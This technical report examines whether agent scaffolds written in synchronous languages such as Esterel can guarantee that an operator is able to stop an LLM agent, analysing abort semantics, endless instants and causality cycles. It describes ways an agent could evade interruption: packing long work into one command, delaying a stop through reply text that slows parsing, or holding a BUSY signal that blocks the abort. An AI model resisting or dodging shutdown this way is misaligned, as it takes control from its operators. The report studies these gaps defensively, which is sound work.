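# Synchronous reactive languages and interruptible LLM agent scaffolding

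## Agent scaffolds, stopping them, and the claim to be tested

Synchronous reactive languages, of which Esterel and Lustre are the best known, are used to write software that responds continuously to its surroundings, such as aircraft flight controls. Their programs run in discrete steps, called instants. In each instant, a program reads its inputs, computes and emits its outputs. According to *Efficient compilation and execution of synchronous programs via type-state programming* (2025), the main reason for this design is that a logical model of time allows formal reasoning about whether a program is correct. Some of that reasoning concerns stopping, because the languages have constructs with precise mathematical definitions that abort or freeze a running computation at a definite instant.

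An AI agent built on a language model also responds to its surroundings, and its operator sometimes needs to stop it. Much of an agent is ordinary code, which a programmer could write in a synchronous language, using the abort statement as a stop button. The question is whether this would guarantee that the operator can always interrupt the agent, and whether the model could still learn to avoid interruption.

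### From prompt to tool call to result

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation. Training sets its numerical parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples, then refine it with methods that include reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Running the trained model on an input is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the parameters. The model can still adapt to its input within a session, but its lasting behaviour comes from training.

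On its own, a model only produces text. It acts through tools, which are operations such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. *How tool use works*, a page by the AI company Anthropic, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model's output may then contain a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," the page states, so other code carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

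Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one such exchange through Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the permissions and working directory, and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model calls the shell tool with a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the tool call and the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. The next output may be another tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of them. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

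Codex resends the whole history with each request because requests are stateless, meaning the server does not need to store the previous one. So between two inferences, the only parts of the agent still running are the Codex program and any tools it has started. The program that keeps an agent going can be very small. In the research prototype of *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the central loop takes 18 lines. It queries the model for the next tool, returns the answer if the requested action is "finish", and exits with an error after a fixed number of iterations.

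Names for this surrounding program vary. The textbook definition in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) is "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness builds prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the program into a harness, which drives the loop and turns outputs into actions, and a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and other services. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) uses "scaffold" for all of it. For convenience, this report also uses "agent scaffold" in the wide sense, to mean the ordinary program that calls a language model, runs its tool calls and starts sub-agents.

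A sub-agent is an additional model conversation that the scaffold opens for a side task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each sub-agent has its own context (the text the model receives), tools and permissions, and returns only a summary of its work to the main conversation. The model's output determines when the scaffold opens a sub-agent. Sub-agents run in the background by default and can start their own sub-agents, down to a depth limit, so stopping an agent can mean stopping a tree of loops.

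Some tools also run outside the developer's program. Anthropic runs web search and certain kinds of code execution in a loop on its own servers, so a single request from the scaffold may trigger several searches before any response comes back.

### Who holds the control flow

Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including which steps repeat and when the program ends. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, drew a now-common distinction between workflows, in which predefined code paths fix the order of model calls and tool calls, and agents proper, in which the model directs its own process.

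In most coding agents, the model controls the loop. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source agents to see what drives each loop. In nine of them, the model selects the tools and controls the exploration. In a tenth, Prometheus, the model chooses tools within each stage, while code controls the moves between stages. Two run through phases in an order set by the scaffold, and in the last, Aider, the user picks the files and starts each cycle.

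Even the nine model-driven agents run on ordinary code. Eight of the 13 scaffolds implement their loop as a "while" statement that breaks on a termination signal. The model's output determines the next action, but the scaffold has to execute that action and can block it, so a stop button can work through the scaffold alone.

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the program much more control. It divides an agent's work into deterministic steps, such as looping, branching and sequencing, and probabilistic steps, such as summarising a text or judging whether a check passed. A program executes the deterministic steps exactly as written. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, including its control decisions when it runs the loop. The paper's example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. If the model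 runs the loop, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or finish early, whereas a three-line "for" loop visits all eight.

They argue that a better model does not remove the difficulty, because errors compound. If each control decision is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* decisions is entirely right with probability *pⁿ*, which is about 0.37 for *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100. Assuming independence favors their argument, since a model can notice a skipped page and go back for it, and fetching a page twice may do no harm. They are still right on the narrower point that sampling gives no guarantee, however good the average.

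Qi and colleagues propose writing the control flow as code and calling the model only where a task needs reasoning or generation. The model is free within a call but cannot alter the program's execution path. This design can still handle some open-ended work. In a search for security flaws, for example, the model chooses each step of a loop, while the program controls the step limit and the stopping checks. They concede that fully exploratory tasks with no known structure may work better with the model in charge. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) had already proposed a similar division, in which source code defines the workflow and the model reasons only within predefined steps.

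The supporting evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop. The program-driven agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 93.5% of browser tasks and 80.0% of tasks spanning several applications, in at most 15 steps. The same model on its own reached 78.5% and 60.2% with up to 100 steps. The gain is sizeable, but the scaffold was also written for desktop tasks, which is an advantage separate from having a program control the loop. The experiment measures whether the agent finishes its tasks and doesn't test stopping it.

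The argument is useful for interruption because it puts the stopping check in code that the model's output cannot rewrite. A synchronous scaffold would take the same idea further but would be somewhat less flexible. Qi and colleagues let the structure of calls grow while the program runs, whereas an Esterel module is a finite state machine whose structure the programmer fixes beforehand.

### Three meanings of "interruptible"

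The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026; lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev) defines interruptibility as people's ability, at any time, to safely pause or stop an agent, redirect it or undo its actions, without the agent being able to interfere. This is a sensible list of what operators want, but it combines several properties that don't always occur together, and a guarantee of one may not extend to the others.

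The narrowest property is that the agent issues no further actions after the stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures this. The agent has a routine task that takes several commands and one tool, which runs them on a remote machine. A halt notice arrives after the first or second command, and the agent counts as stopped only if it issues no more commands. In one version of the test, the notice appears in the output of the agent's command. Whether the agent stops then depends on what the model produces next, so the test measures the model's compliance. A stop in the scaffold would aim at the same outcome without relying on that compliance.

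A second property is the state in which the agent leaves its environment. Suppose an agent is moving a database table and has deleted the old copy but not yet written the new one. If it halts then, it takes no further action, but the table is lost. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, therefore expects a safe agent to hold or cancel its queued operations, preserve a checkpoint, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that overseers must be able to track the sub-processes an agent has delegated elsewhere, and that activity should resume safely if the interruption proves unwarranted. The Singapore report goes further and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

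The remaining property is about the model. An agent could obey every stop today and still learn, through further training, to make stops rarer or less effective. For example, it might pack a long job into a single command, leaving no gap in which to halt it. Research on safe interruptibility examines whether a learning agent comes to avoid interruptions or to seek them. This differs from the Singapore report's requirement that the agent be unable to tamper with the switch, because a model with no access to the switch might still learn to act so that nobody presses it in time.

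*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" in another sense, for an agent that adapts well when the user adds to, revises or retracts a request partway through a task. This sense is outside the question here because adapting well is a skill of the model, which no programming language could provide.

### What "by construction" means

Testing an agent measures how often it stops in a set of trials, for particular models and tasks. By contrast, a language has a property *φ* by construction when *φ* holds for every program *P* in *L*, the set of programs the language accepts. Once someone has proved this guarantee for the language, programmers don't need to test each program for it. For example, nobody tests whether the "for" loop over eight web pages runs its body eight times.

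For a synchronous scaffold, the property of interest would be roughly that once the stop signal is present, the scaffold starts no new action until someone restarts it. In Esterel the whole arrangement takes three lines:

```
abort
  run AGENT_LOOP
when STOP
```

If abort works as defined, the contents of AGENT_LOOP should not matter, whether it is 18 lines or a million, and even if its author was careless. This is the idea's appeal, and it matches advice that policy bodies already give. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* companion report advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system.

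### The claim in six premises

The literatures on synchronous languages and agents have developed separately. The claim connecting them is reconstructed from both and has six premises.

1. Every action passes through the scaffold. The model only emits requests, and nothing happens in the world until the scaffold acts on one.

2. Abort and suspension govern everything inside them, and nothing inside can block them. An abort ends a computation when a given signal, a named event that is present or absent in each instant, is present. Suspension freezes a computation for every instant in which a condition holds. In *Timetide* (2025), a recent language of the synchronous type, the outermost of several nested aborts has priority, which is the kind of rule this premise relies on.

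3. Every instant ends soon. A synchronous program takes in its inputs at the start of an instant, so a stop that arrives in the middle has to wait for the next one.

4. Model calls and tools end when told to. They take real time and run outside the synchronous program, which can send them a message to end but does not itself execute them.

5. The compiled program does what the semantics says. The proof concerns the mathematical definition of the language, while the computer runs machine code.

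6. Interruptions do not teach the model to act against them.

From these the conclusion follows that the operator can always interrupt the agent, and that the model cannot learn a way around it.

The first five premises support the guarantee of interruption, in the narrow sense that the agent issues no further action. None of the six covers the state in which the world is left, so an operator who also wants the database table back needs something more. The sixth premise supports the claim about learning, which is logically separate because a stop that works every time does not determine how later training uses the interrupted runs.

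## Time as a sequence of instants

An agent scaffold spends most of its running time waiting for a model's reply, a command's result or a user's message. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) defines a reactive system as one that continuously interacts with a physical environment that cannot wait for it. *The Esterel v5 Language Primer* (Berry, 2000) distinguishes reactive systems from transformational ones, such as compilers, which compute an output and stop, and from interactive ones, such as operating systems, which serve requests when they can.

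A scaffold is partly interactive and partly reactive. Its exchange with the model's server is interactive, because the server can wait for the next request. But if an operator sees the agent deleting the wrong folder, the scaffold has to be reactive, because the deletion continues while the scaffold is busy.

### A robot car and three languages

In 1982, Jean-Paul Marmorat and Jean-Paul Rigault, researchers at the École des Mines in Sophia-Antipolis, were designing a robot car for a race run by a microcomputer journal. According to Berry, existing languages did not let them write control algorithms the way they thought about them. They wanted statements for delays and for preemption, which means ending or freezing a running computation from outside it. They also wanted the repetition of any signal to count as a unit of time. Berry, then a theorist of programming languages, worked out a mathematical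 meaning for their draft, which became Esterel.

Esterel's sister languages, Lustre and Signal, appeared in France in the same decade. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs developed Lustre in Grenoble, and Paul Le Guernic and Albert Benveniste developed Signal in Rennes. *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later* (Benveniste, Caspi et al., 2003) compares the three languages. An Esterel program is a set of commands, some running side by side. A Lustre program is a set of equations between sequences of values, so an equation such as X = Y + Z holds at every step. Signal treats each step as a constraint that may have zero, one or several solutions, and the compiler must establish that there is exactly one before it generates code. A scaffold mostly decides what to start and what to stop, which is the kind of work Esterel is designed for.

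### One reaction

An instant is also called a reaction or a tick. Within an instant, the parts of an Esterel program communicate through signals, which are either present or absent and can also carry a value. Signals are broadcast, so each one has the same status throughout the program in a given instant. *The Synchronous Language Esterel* (Edwards, 2002) compares signals to wires because their presence does not carry over to the next instant. If an operator's STOP signal is present for only one instant, a part of the program that checks for it later will not detect it. Esterel's preemption statements avoid this problem by testing their condition in every instant while their body runs, although the default form skips the instant in which the body starts.

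Mathematically, a reaction is a function *f* from the current state and inputs to the next state and outputs:

(*s*ₙ₊₁, *o*ₙ) = *f*(*s*ₙ, *i*ₙ)

A finite-state machine that works this way is a Mealy machine. The parts of a program may exchange many signals within one instant. Liquori and Mendler (2024), in *Strong Priority and Determinacy in Timed CCS*, call these exchanges micro-steps. The outcome is settled once every part has paused. Seen from outside, the whole exchange is a single step of the machine.

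Berry's standard example, ABRO, emits an output as soon as two inputs have both occurred, and starts afresh whenever a third input occurs. With the signals renamed, it could be the approval step of a scaffold, which runs a tool once the model has requested it and the user has agreed:

```
loop
  [ await CALL || await OK ];
  emit RUN
each RESET
```

The two `await` statements run side by side, and each ends in the first later instant in which its signal is present. Once both have ended, the program emits RUN in that same instant. One possible run looks like this:

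| Instant | State before | Inputs present | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not started | none | none | waiting for both |
| 2 | waiting for both | CALL | none | waiting for OK |
| 3 | waiting for OK | OK | RUN | done |
| 4 | done | RESET | none | waiting for both |
| 5 | waiting for both | CALL, OK | RUN | done |
| 6 | done | CALL, OK, RESET | none | waiting for both |

In instant 6, the request, the approval and the reset arrive together. The reset takes priority, so the tool doesn't run. In an ordinary program with a separate handler for each event, the result could depend on which handler ran first.

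### Logical and physical time

The numbering of the instants is called logical time. It gives their order but not how long they last or how far apart they are. The synchrony hypothesis is the assumption that a reaction takes no time, so the outputs *o*ₙ occur at the same moment as the inputs *i*ₙ.

No computer is infinitely fast, but assuming so can be a good approximation. Berry compares the assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which treats planets as points and gravity as instantaneous so that their paths can be computed with a reasonable estimate of the error. The slides of Berry (2012), in *The Informatics of Time and Events*, give a musical example in which players and listeners in a small room can ignore the time sound takes to travel, but a big orchestra needs a conductor whom everyone can see.

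*A synchronous rendering of hybrid systems for designing Plant-on-a-Chip (PoC)* (2015) gives the usual condition for the approximation. The longest reaction must be shorter than the shortest gap between input events, so that each reaction ends before the next inputs arrive.

The instants don't need to be evenly spaced. Benveniste and colleagues describe two common ways to run a synchronous program. An event-driven loop reacts whenever an input arrives, and a sample-driven loop reacts at each tick of a timer. The Sparse Synchronous Model of Hui and Edwards has no periodic timer and lets time advance by any amount between instants. A runtime can also track physical time where it matters. In *Modal Reactors* (2023), each event carries a time value, which helps keep the program in step with physical time and lets programmers state deadlines.

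Suppose a scaffold's longest reaction takes 2 milliseconds, model replies take 3 to 90 seconds, and tool results take 50 milliseconds to 10 minutes. These numbers are invented but realistic. If one agent does one thing at a time, the shortest wait is 25 times as long as the longest reaction. If the operator presses stop just after a reaction has begun, the program finishes that reaction, reads the stop and reacts to it within 4 milliseconds. A sample-driven scaffold with a tick every 100 milliseconds would need at most 102 milliseconds. Both delays are short enough for a human operator.

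Model servers can send a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the margin can disappear if the scaffold treats each token as a separate event. Twenty sub-agents that each receive 50 tokens per second produce 1,000 events per second, while a scaffold with 2-millisecond reactions can handle 500. After one minute, 30,000 events are waiting, and a stop at the back of the queue takes another minute to reach the program. The programmer can avoid this by putting everything that has arrived since the last reaction into one instant, or by treating only complete replies as inputs.

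Waiting for the model inside a reaction would be a worse mistake, because the longest reaction would then take 90 seconds and the stop might take just as long. Slow work has to run outside the instant, with only its result coming back as an input.

### Tokens, tool calls and money as clocks

Time in Esterel is multiform, meaning that the repetition of any signal can serve as a clock. Seconds are one such signal, and the language has no built-in second or millisecond. Berry gives the example of a driver at 100 km/h who sees an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The timing constraint is 50 metres, because the car has to stop within that distance, however many seconds this takes. Halbwachs and colleagues explain that in Lustre, too, a "millisecond" input is one time-scale among others.

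Berry's main example is a runner who goes to the stadium every morning and does a fixed number of laps. In each lap, the runner walks for 100 metres, then jumps at every step for 15 seconds, then runs at full speed until the lap ends. The program counts metres, steps, seconds, laps and mornings in the same way, and ends each activity when its count is complete. The end of the lap takes priority over the phases inside it, so if a lap is shorter than 100 metres, the runner walks all of it and never jumps.

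A scaffold could use the same structure to give an agent more freedom as a task goes on:

```
abort
  abort sustain READ_ONLY when 20 TOOL_CALL;
  abort
    every WRITE do emit ASK_USER end every
  when 10 MINUTE;
  sustain FREE_RUN
when TASK_END
```

The `sustain` statement emits its signal in every instant. For the first 20 tool calls, the agent may only read files. For the next ten minutes, the scaffold asks the user about every write. After that, the agent works freely until the task ends.

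Plain signals can undercount money or tokens because each signal is either present or absent in an instant. "500 CENT" means 500 instants in which CENT is present, so a model reply that costs 12 cents would count as one. Similarly, if three sub-agents make a tool call in the same instant, TOOL_CALL counts once. Esterel solves this with signals that have a value and a rule for combining several values in one instant. Berry uses addition to count simultaneous votes, and a scaffold could add up costs in the same way, keep a running total and stop the agent when the total reaches a limit.

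The choice of clock also affects what a limit guarantees. If a command hangs, the next TOOL_CALL never occurs, so a limit of 20 calls never takes effect. A model can also slow this clock by packing a long job into a single command. A limit on how long an agent can run unattended should count something the agent doesn't produce, such as minutes from the computer's clock. But MINUTE is still an input, and the program only reads it if it reaches the next instant.

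### Instants that never end

The third premise of the claim was that every instant ends soon. Berry's description of the compiled code shows why the claim needs this premise. The compiler turns a module M into a C function, M(), that carries out one reaction. Each input has its own function that marks it as present. The surrounding program calls these input functions and then M(), and it must not call any input function while M() is running. So if M() never returns, the program never reads the stop signal. Wrapping the agent in an abort statement does not help, because the test for the stop signal is part of M().

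One way to get an endless instant is a loop without a pause. A careless programmer might write this to repeat a request until the model replies:

```
loop
  present REPLY else emit RETRY end
end loop
```

The body takes no logical time, so the loop would repeat forever within one instant. Esterel compilers reject it because every path through a loop's body must include a delay. Adding `pause` after the test fixes this. The check is deliberately strict. Berry gives an example in which the only instantaneous path requires two inputs that the programmer has declared can never occur together. The compiler still rejects the loop, and the programmer has to add a `pause` that will never run. Céu, a more recent language with the same model of time, has a similar rule. Its *Tutorial* explains that a program could not handle further inputs if one of its parts never halted.

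According to Halbwachs and colleagues, the code for a compiled reaction contains no loops, so engineers can estimate its longest running time quite accurately on a given machine. Berry is less confident about such estimates for software, because delays inside modern processors are hard to predict. Precise timing estimates matter less for a scaffold than for an aircraft. If the scaffold's reactions take 2 milliseconds and its operator can tolerate a delay of a second, a rough measurement is enough.

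The compiler checks for endless loops in these languages, so programmers who borrow only the languages' style can lose that check. *Tempo* (Dabrowski, 2026) rebuilds logical instants, signals and a form of abort as a library for OCaml, a general-purpose language. An instant in Tempo lasts until no work remains for it. Since the ordinary OCaml compiler accepts functions that call themselves forever, a loop without a pause would compile and then hang. The same would apply to a synchronous library in Python or JavaScript, which are more likely choices for a scaffold.

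The other way to get an endless instant is to call code outside the synchronous language. Esterel leaves most data handling to a host language such as C. The programmer declares a procedure's name and argument types, and the call, in Berry's words, "is assumed to be instantaneous". The compiler cannot check this because it doesn't have access to the procedure's code. A procedure that sends a request to a model and waits for the answer would compile without a warning. If the connection hung and the procedure had no time limit, the whole scaffold, including its stop button, would hang too.

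Outputs carry the same risk. For each output signal it emits, M() calls a function that the programmer wrote. If one of these functions writes to a log and the write blocks, for example because another program has stopped reading from a full buffer, the instant does not end.

A host call can also return far too late. Van den Vonder, Renaux and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Awkward Squad for Reactive Programming*, call this the "Reactive Thread Hijacking Problem". Their example is a program that checks whether a text matches the pattern (A+)*B, which means groups of As followed by a B. The search fails after 112 steps on a text of five As with no B, but takes about 3 quadrillion steps on 50 As, or roughly 35 days at a billion steps per second.

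This is a realistic danger for scaffolds, because some search the model's reply for a tool call. If the search pattern were badly chosen, the text of the reply would determine how long the instant lasts. A model could then delay its own interruption, by accident or on purpose, without access to the stop button.

The language therefore only partly guarantees Premise 3. The compiler rules out endless loops in the synchronous code, but the programmer must ensure that every host function returns quickly. Van den Vonder and colleagues discuss stricter languages, in which every program provably terminates or its running time does not depend on the size of its input. Stricter guarantees limit which programs one can write. They propose keeping long computations out of the reactive part and running them elsewhere. A scaffold could do the same. Counters, comparisons and lookups in small tables can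 stay inside the instant, while model calls, tool calls and any search through text of unlimited length should run outside it.

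## Abort, and whether anything inside can block it

The claim's second premise was that an abort governs everything inside it and that nothing inside can block it. Whether this is true depends on which form of abort the programmer chooses and which signals the stop condition contains.

### Four forms of abort

The basic statement is `abort p when S`, where the body `p` can be any statement. Berry defines it with three rules. `p` starts in the same instant as the whole statement, whether or not `S` is present. If `p` finishes before `S` occurs, the whole statement finishes. If `S` occurs while `p` is still active, the whole statement ends at once and `p` does not run in that instant.

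This default form is strong, meaning the body doesn't run in the instant of the stop. It is also delayed, meaning the test for S begins only in the instant after the start. The keyword `weak` lets the body run one last time in the instant of the stop, and `immediate` extends the test to the starting instant. The two keywords are independent, so there are four forms.

The table shows how they differ when the body is `sustain ACT`, which emits ACT in every instant, and STOP is present in instants 1 and 3.

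| Form | Instant 1 (STOP) | Instant 2 | Instant 3 (STOP) | Instant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `abort ... when STOP` | ACT | ACT | ends without ACT | over |
| `weak abort ... when STOP` | ACT | ACT | ACT, then ends | over |
| `abort ... when immediate STOP` | ends without ACT | over | over | over |
| `weak abort ... when immediate STOP` | ACT, then ends | over | over | over |

If ACT starts a tool call, a weak abort allows one more call after the operator presses stop. One reaction takes only milliseconds, but that is long enough to send a command that deletes a folder. A scaffold that must not start a new action in the instant of the stop therefore needs a strong abort.

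The delayed forms have a different gap. Suppose a scaffold starts an agent whenever a task arrives:

```
every TASK do
  abort
    run AGENT_LOOP
  when STOP
end every
```

If TASK and STOP arrive in the same instant, the new abort does not react to the STOP and the agent starts. This is rare if the program reacts to each input separately, but more common if it puts all waiting inputs into one instant to avoid a queue. Writing `when immediate STOP` fixes this, as does moving the abort outside the `every` statement, where it is already active when the task arrives.

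Strong abort can also lose events, which Berry illustrates with a speedometer. The program counts centimetres, and once a second it aborts the count, reports the total and starts again. If a centimetre and a second arrive together, the centimetre is lost, because the strong abort keeps the old counter from running and the new counter is delayed, so it ignores its first instant. A weak abort would count the centimetre towards the old second, and an immediate counter would count it towards the new one, but using both would count it twice.

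A scaffold that totals an agent's spending by the hour could lose the price of a model reply in the same way. Weak abort suits this kind of bookkeeping and strong abort suits anything that starts an action, and one program can use both.

### Building abort from smaller parts

*The Constructive Semantics of Pure Esterel* (Berry, 2002) derives abort from more basic statements, and the derivation shows why the body cannot interfere with it.

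A trap is a named exit point. When code inside `trap T in ... end trap` executes `exit T`, the trap statement ends in that instant. Branches running in parallel with the exit still complete their work for the instant, so a trap aborts its body weakly. If several branches exit nested traps in the same instant, the outermost of those traps takes priority.

Weak abort is a trap with a wait running beside the body:

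```
trap T in
  p; exit T
||
  await S; exit T
end trap
```

The upper branch leaves the trap if the body finishes by itself, and the lower branch leaves it when S occurs. For a strong abort, the programmer also suspends the body whenever S is present:

```
trap T in
  suspend p when S; exit T
||
  await S; exit T
end trap
```

Strong abort differs from weak abort only by suspension, so *Representation and Analysis of Reactive Behaviors* (André, 1996) describes it as weak abort combined with suspension.

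The rule for combining the two branches determines what happens in the instant of the stop. Rieg and Berry (2025), in *Towards a Coq-verified Chain of Esterel Semantics*, explain that every statement returns a numeric completion code in each instant it runs. Code 0 means the statement has finished, and code 1 means it has paused until the next instant. Code 2 is an exit from the nearest enclosing trap, code 3 an exit from the next trap out, and so on. A parallel statement returns the largest code among its branches.

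Suppose the agent is in the middle of its work under a strong abort, and STOP is present:

1. The `suspend` statement tests STOP, does not run the body and returns 1.
2. The `await` statement finishes, and `exit T` returns 2.
3. The parallel statement returns max(1, 2) = 2.
4. The trap catches the 2 and ends, and the frozen state of the body disappears with it.

The body contributes a 1 to this calculation whatever code it contains. The same point can be put as a function. Let *f*(*s*, *E*) be the reaction of the body from state *s* when *E* is the set of signals present. After the starting instant, the reaction *A* of the strong abort is:

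*A*(*s*, *E*) = end, with no output from the body, if S ∈ *E*

*A*(*s*, *E*) = *f*(*s*, *E*), if S ∉ *E*

The function *f* does not appear in the first line, so no choice of *f* can change the result. The lecture slides *Esterel II* (von Hanxleden, 2020) give the same rule in words: if S holds, "no action of p is executed".

In many ordinary languages, a cancelled computation receives an exception that its own code can catch and ignore. An Esterel body can't block an abort this way, because a trap inside the body catches only exits that the body itself executes, and the exit that ends the body is in the other branch. Declaring a local signal also named STOP doesn't block the abort either. The new signal hides the original only from code inside its scope, and the abort is outside that scope, so it still tests the original.

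### How a weak abort can lose a stop

Under a weak abort, the body does run in the instant of the stop, so its completion code counts. The definitions then allow a failure that the Esterel literature cited here does not discuss. Consider a scaffold that restarts its agent after an error:

```
loop
  trap RETRY in
    weak abort
      p
    when STOP;
    halt
  end trap
end loop
```

Here `p` is the agent's code, which executes `exit RETRY` after an error. The `halt` statement waits forever, so the programmer expects nothing more to happen after a stop.

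Suppose an error and a STOP occur in the same instant. The weak abort contains a hidden trap T, as shown above, and RETRY is one trap further out. The body therefore returns 3 and the waiting branch returns 2, so the parallel statement returns 3. Control leaves RETRY and skips `halt`, and the loop starts a new agent in the same instant. The new weak abort is delayed, so it ignores the STOP. The old agent has ended, but the operator has to press stop again to end the new one.

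With a strong abort, the body returns 1, control reaches `halt`, and the agent stays stopped. Moving the weak abort outside the loop would also work, because an exit from RETRY could no longer bypass it.

### Priority by nesting

A scaffold usually has several reasons to stop something. A sub-agent may run out of budget, a user may cancel a task, and an operator may want to stop everything. In Esterel, the programmer ranks these reasons by nesting the aborts:

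```
abort
  abort
    run AGENT_LOOP
  when BUDGET do
    emit ASK_SUMMARY
  end abort
when STOP
```

If the budget runs out, the scaffold asks the model to summarize its work, unless the operator presses stop in the same instant. Berry points out that this needs no special priority rule. The inner abort is part of the outer abort's body, so when STOP is present, the inner abort doesn't run and never tests BUDGET. The same holds for any depth of nesting, including a tree of sub-agents, as long as they all run inside the outer abort.

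If the outer abort were weak, the inner one would run for one last instant and emit ASK_SUMMARY. The operator's stop would still end everything, but only after one more request to the model.

Esterel can nest aborts in this way because it follows Berry's argument that preemption should be orthogonal to sequencing and concurrency, meaning that a programmer can apply it to any statement, however complex. André quotes Berry's 1993 definition, in which preemption "consists in denying the right to work to a process", permanently for abortion and temporarily for suspension. André adds that real-time operating systems and interrupt-driven programs depend heavily on preemption. Yet most models of concurrent processes treat it as secondary to communication, and most of those that combine it with concurrency have complex or vague definitions.

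The ABRO program, used as a scaffold's approval step in the previous section, shows the practical benefit. The reset signal has to appear eight times in a state machine version, because every state needs its own reset rule, but only once in Esterel. With *n* signals to wait for instead of two, the waiting part of the state machine grows to 2ⁿ states, while the Esterel program grows by one `await` per signal.

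The saving matters for safety because a programmer who handles the stop separately in each state can forget one, and the agent then cannot be stopped in that state. Three sub-agents with five states each have 5³ = 125 combined states. A single abort around all three covers every combined state, including any added later.

### What the condition contains

The argument so far assumes that S is present, and Esterel gives an agent no direct way to prevent that. According to Rieg and Berry, a signal is present if the environment supplies it as an input or if the program executes an `emit` for it, and otherwise it is absent. Esterel has no statement for making a signal absent. If the environment makes STOP present, it is present for the whole program in that instant.

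Code inside the abort can therefore only add signals, and the effect depends on how the condition uses them. An extra signal can make `STOP or ALARM` true and never makes it false, but an extra BUSY makes `STOP and not BUSY` false.

A programmer might write this for a good reason, such as letting an agent finish moving a database table before it stops. But whatever emits BUSY can then prevent the stop. If BUSY comes from a file manager that runs beside the agent and emits it during every file operation, the agent can keep the condition false by always keeping a file operation running.

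Premise 2 therefore holds for a strong abort whose condition is one input signal, or several joined by `or`, with `immediate` to cover the starting instant. A condition that contains `not` needs a separate argument about what controls the negated signal.

### Conditions that depend on the body

If the body itself emits a signal in the condition, the question becomes harder, because the body's reaction and the condition depend on each other within one instant. The simplest example is:

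```
abort
  pause; emit S
when S
```

Assume S is a local signal, so only this `emit` can make it present. The body pauses in the first instant, and the abort tests S in the second. If S is present, the strong abort keeps the body from running, so nothing emits S and it must be absent. If S is absent, the body runs and emits S, so it must be present. Both cases are contradictory, so the program has no consistent reaction. Berry compares a similar program to the liar paradox.

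If the abort is weak, the body runs whether or not the condition is true, and it emits S. The only consistent result is therefore that S is present, the condition is true, and the statement ends.

A case in which the presence of a signal depends on itself within one instant is a causality cycle. One can write such cases as equations in which 1 means present and 0 means absent. The table gives the equations for the critical instant, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

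| Program | Equation | Consistent results | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| `abort pause; emit S when S` | S = ¬S | none | rejects |
| `weak abort pause; emit S when S` | S = 1 | S present | accepts |
| `abort sustain BUSY when [STOP and not BUSY]`, with STOP present | BUSY = BUSY | BUSY present or absent | rejects |
| `present S then emit S else emit S end` | S = S ∨ ¬S | S present | rejects |

The program with BUSY has two consistent outcomes when the stop button is pressed. If BUSY is absent, the abort condition is true, so the body doesn't run and nothing emits BUSY. If BUSY is present, the condition is false, so the body runs and emits BUSY. The definition therefore doesn't determine whether the agent stops. Esterel requires exactly one reaction to every input, so the compiler rejects the program.

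### How the compiler decides

The last program in the table has exactly one consistent result, but the compiler rejects it too. Esterel requires a program to reach its result in a particular way, which Berry calls constructive, and this program does not.

At the start of an instant, the status of each input is known, and every other signal is unknown. The analysis then derives facts one at a time. A signal becomes present once an `emit` for it definitely runs, and absent once no remaining `emit` for it can run. A branch of a test runs only once the status of the tested signal is known. The analysis never assumes a status to check whether it works out. If it can derive nothing more while a signal is still unknown, the program is not constructive.

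In `present S then emit S else emit S end`, the test has to wait until S is known, and S stays unknown until one of the branches runs or neither can. In ordinary logic, S would be present because both branches emit it, but that reasoning uses the test's result before the test has taken place.

The analysis tests the condition of a strong abort before it runs the body. In the second instant of `abort pause; emit S when S`, it gets stuck because S is still unknown, so it can neither run the body nor rule it out. With a weak abort, it can run the body without knowing S. The body then emits S, and the abort exits.

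The compiler can translate an Esterel program into logic gates, and Berry reports that the program is constructive exactly when its circuit settles to stable voltages for all possible delays in its gates and wires. A circuit for S = S ∨ ¬S can fail to settle, even though the equation has a single solution.

Many synchronous languages use a cruder test and reject every program in which a signal could depend on itself. Version 4 of the Esterel compiler did the same, and its users objected. Rieg and Berry describe a complaint from a team at Dassault Aviation. In the team's programs, signal S2 depended on S3 in one branch of a test, and S3 depended on S2 in the other. The two branches can never run in the same instant, so the cycle is harmless. The constructive analysis in version 5 accepts such programs.

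The timing of the check matters for a scaffold. The Esterel v5 compiler analyses all reachable cases before the program runs, but the Esterel library for Racket, a general-purpose language, raises an error during the instant in which the problem occurs. The BUSY program has a problem only when STOP is present, so under the Racket library it could run normally for months and fail when the operator first presses stop. The effect on the agent would depend on how the surrounding program handles the error.

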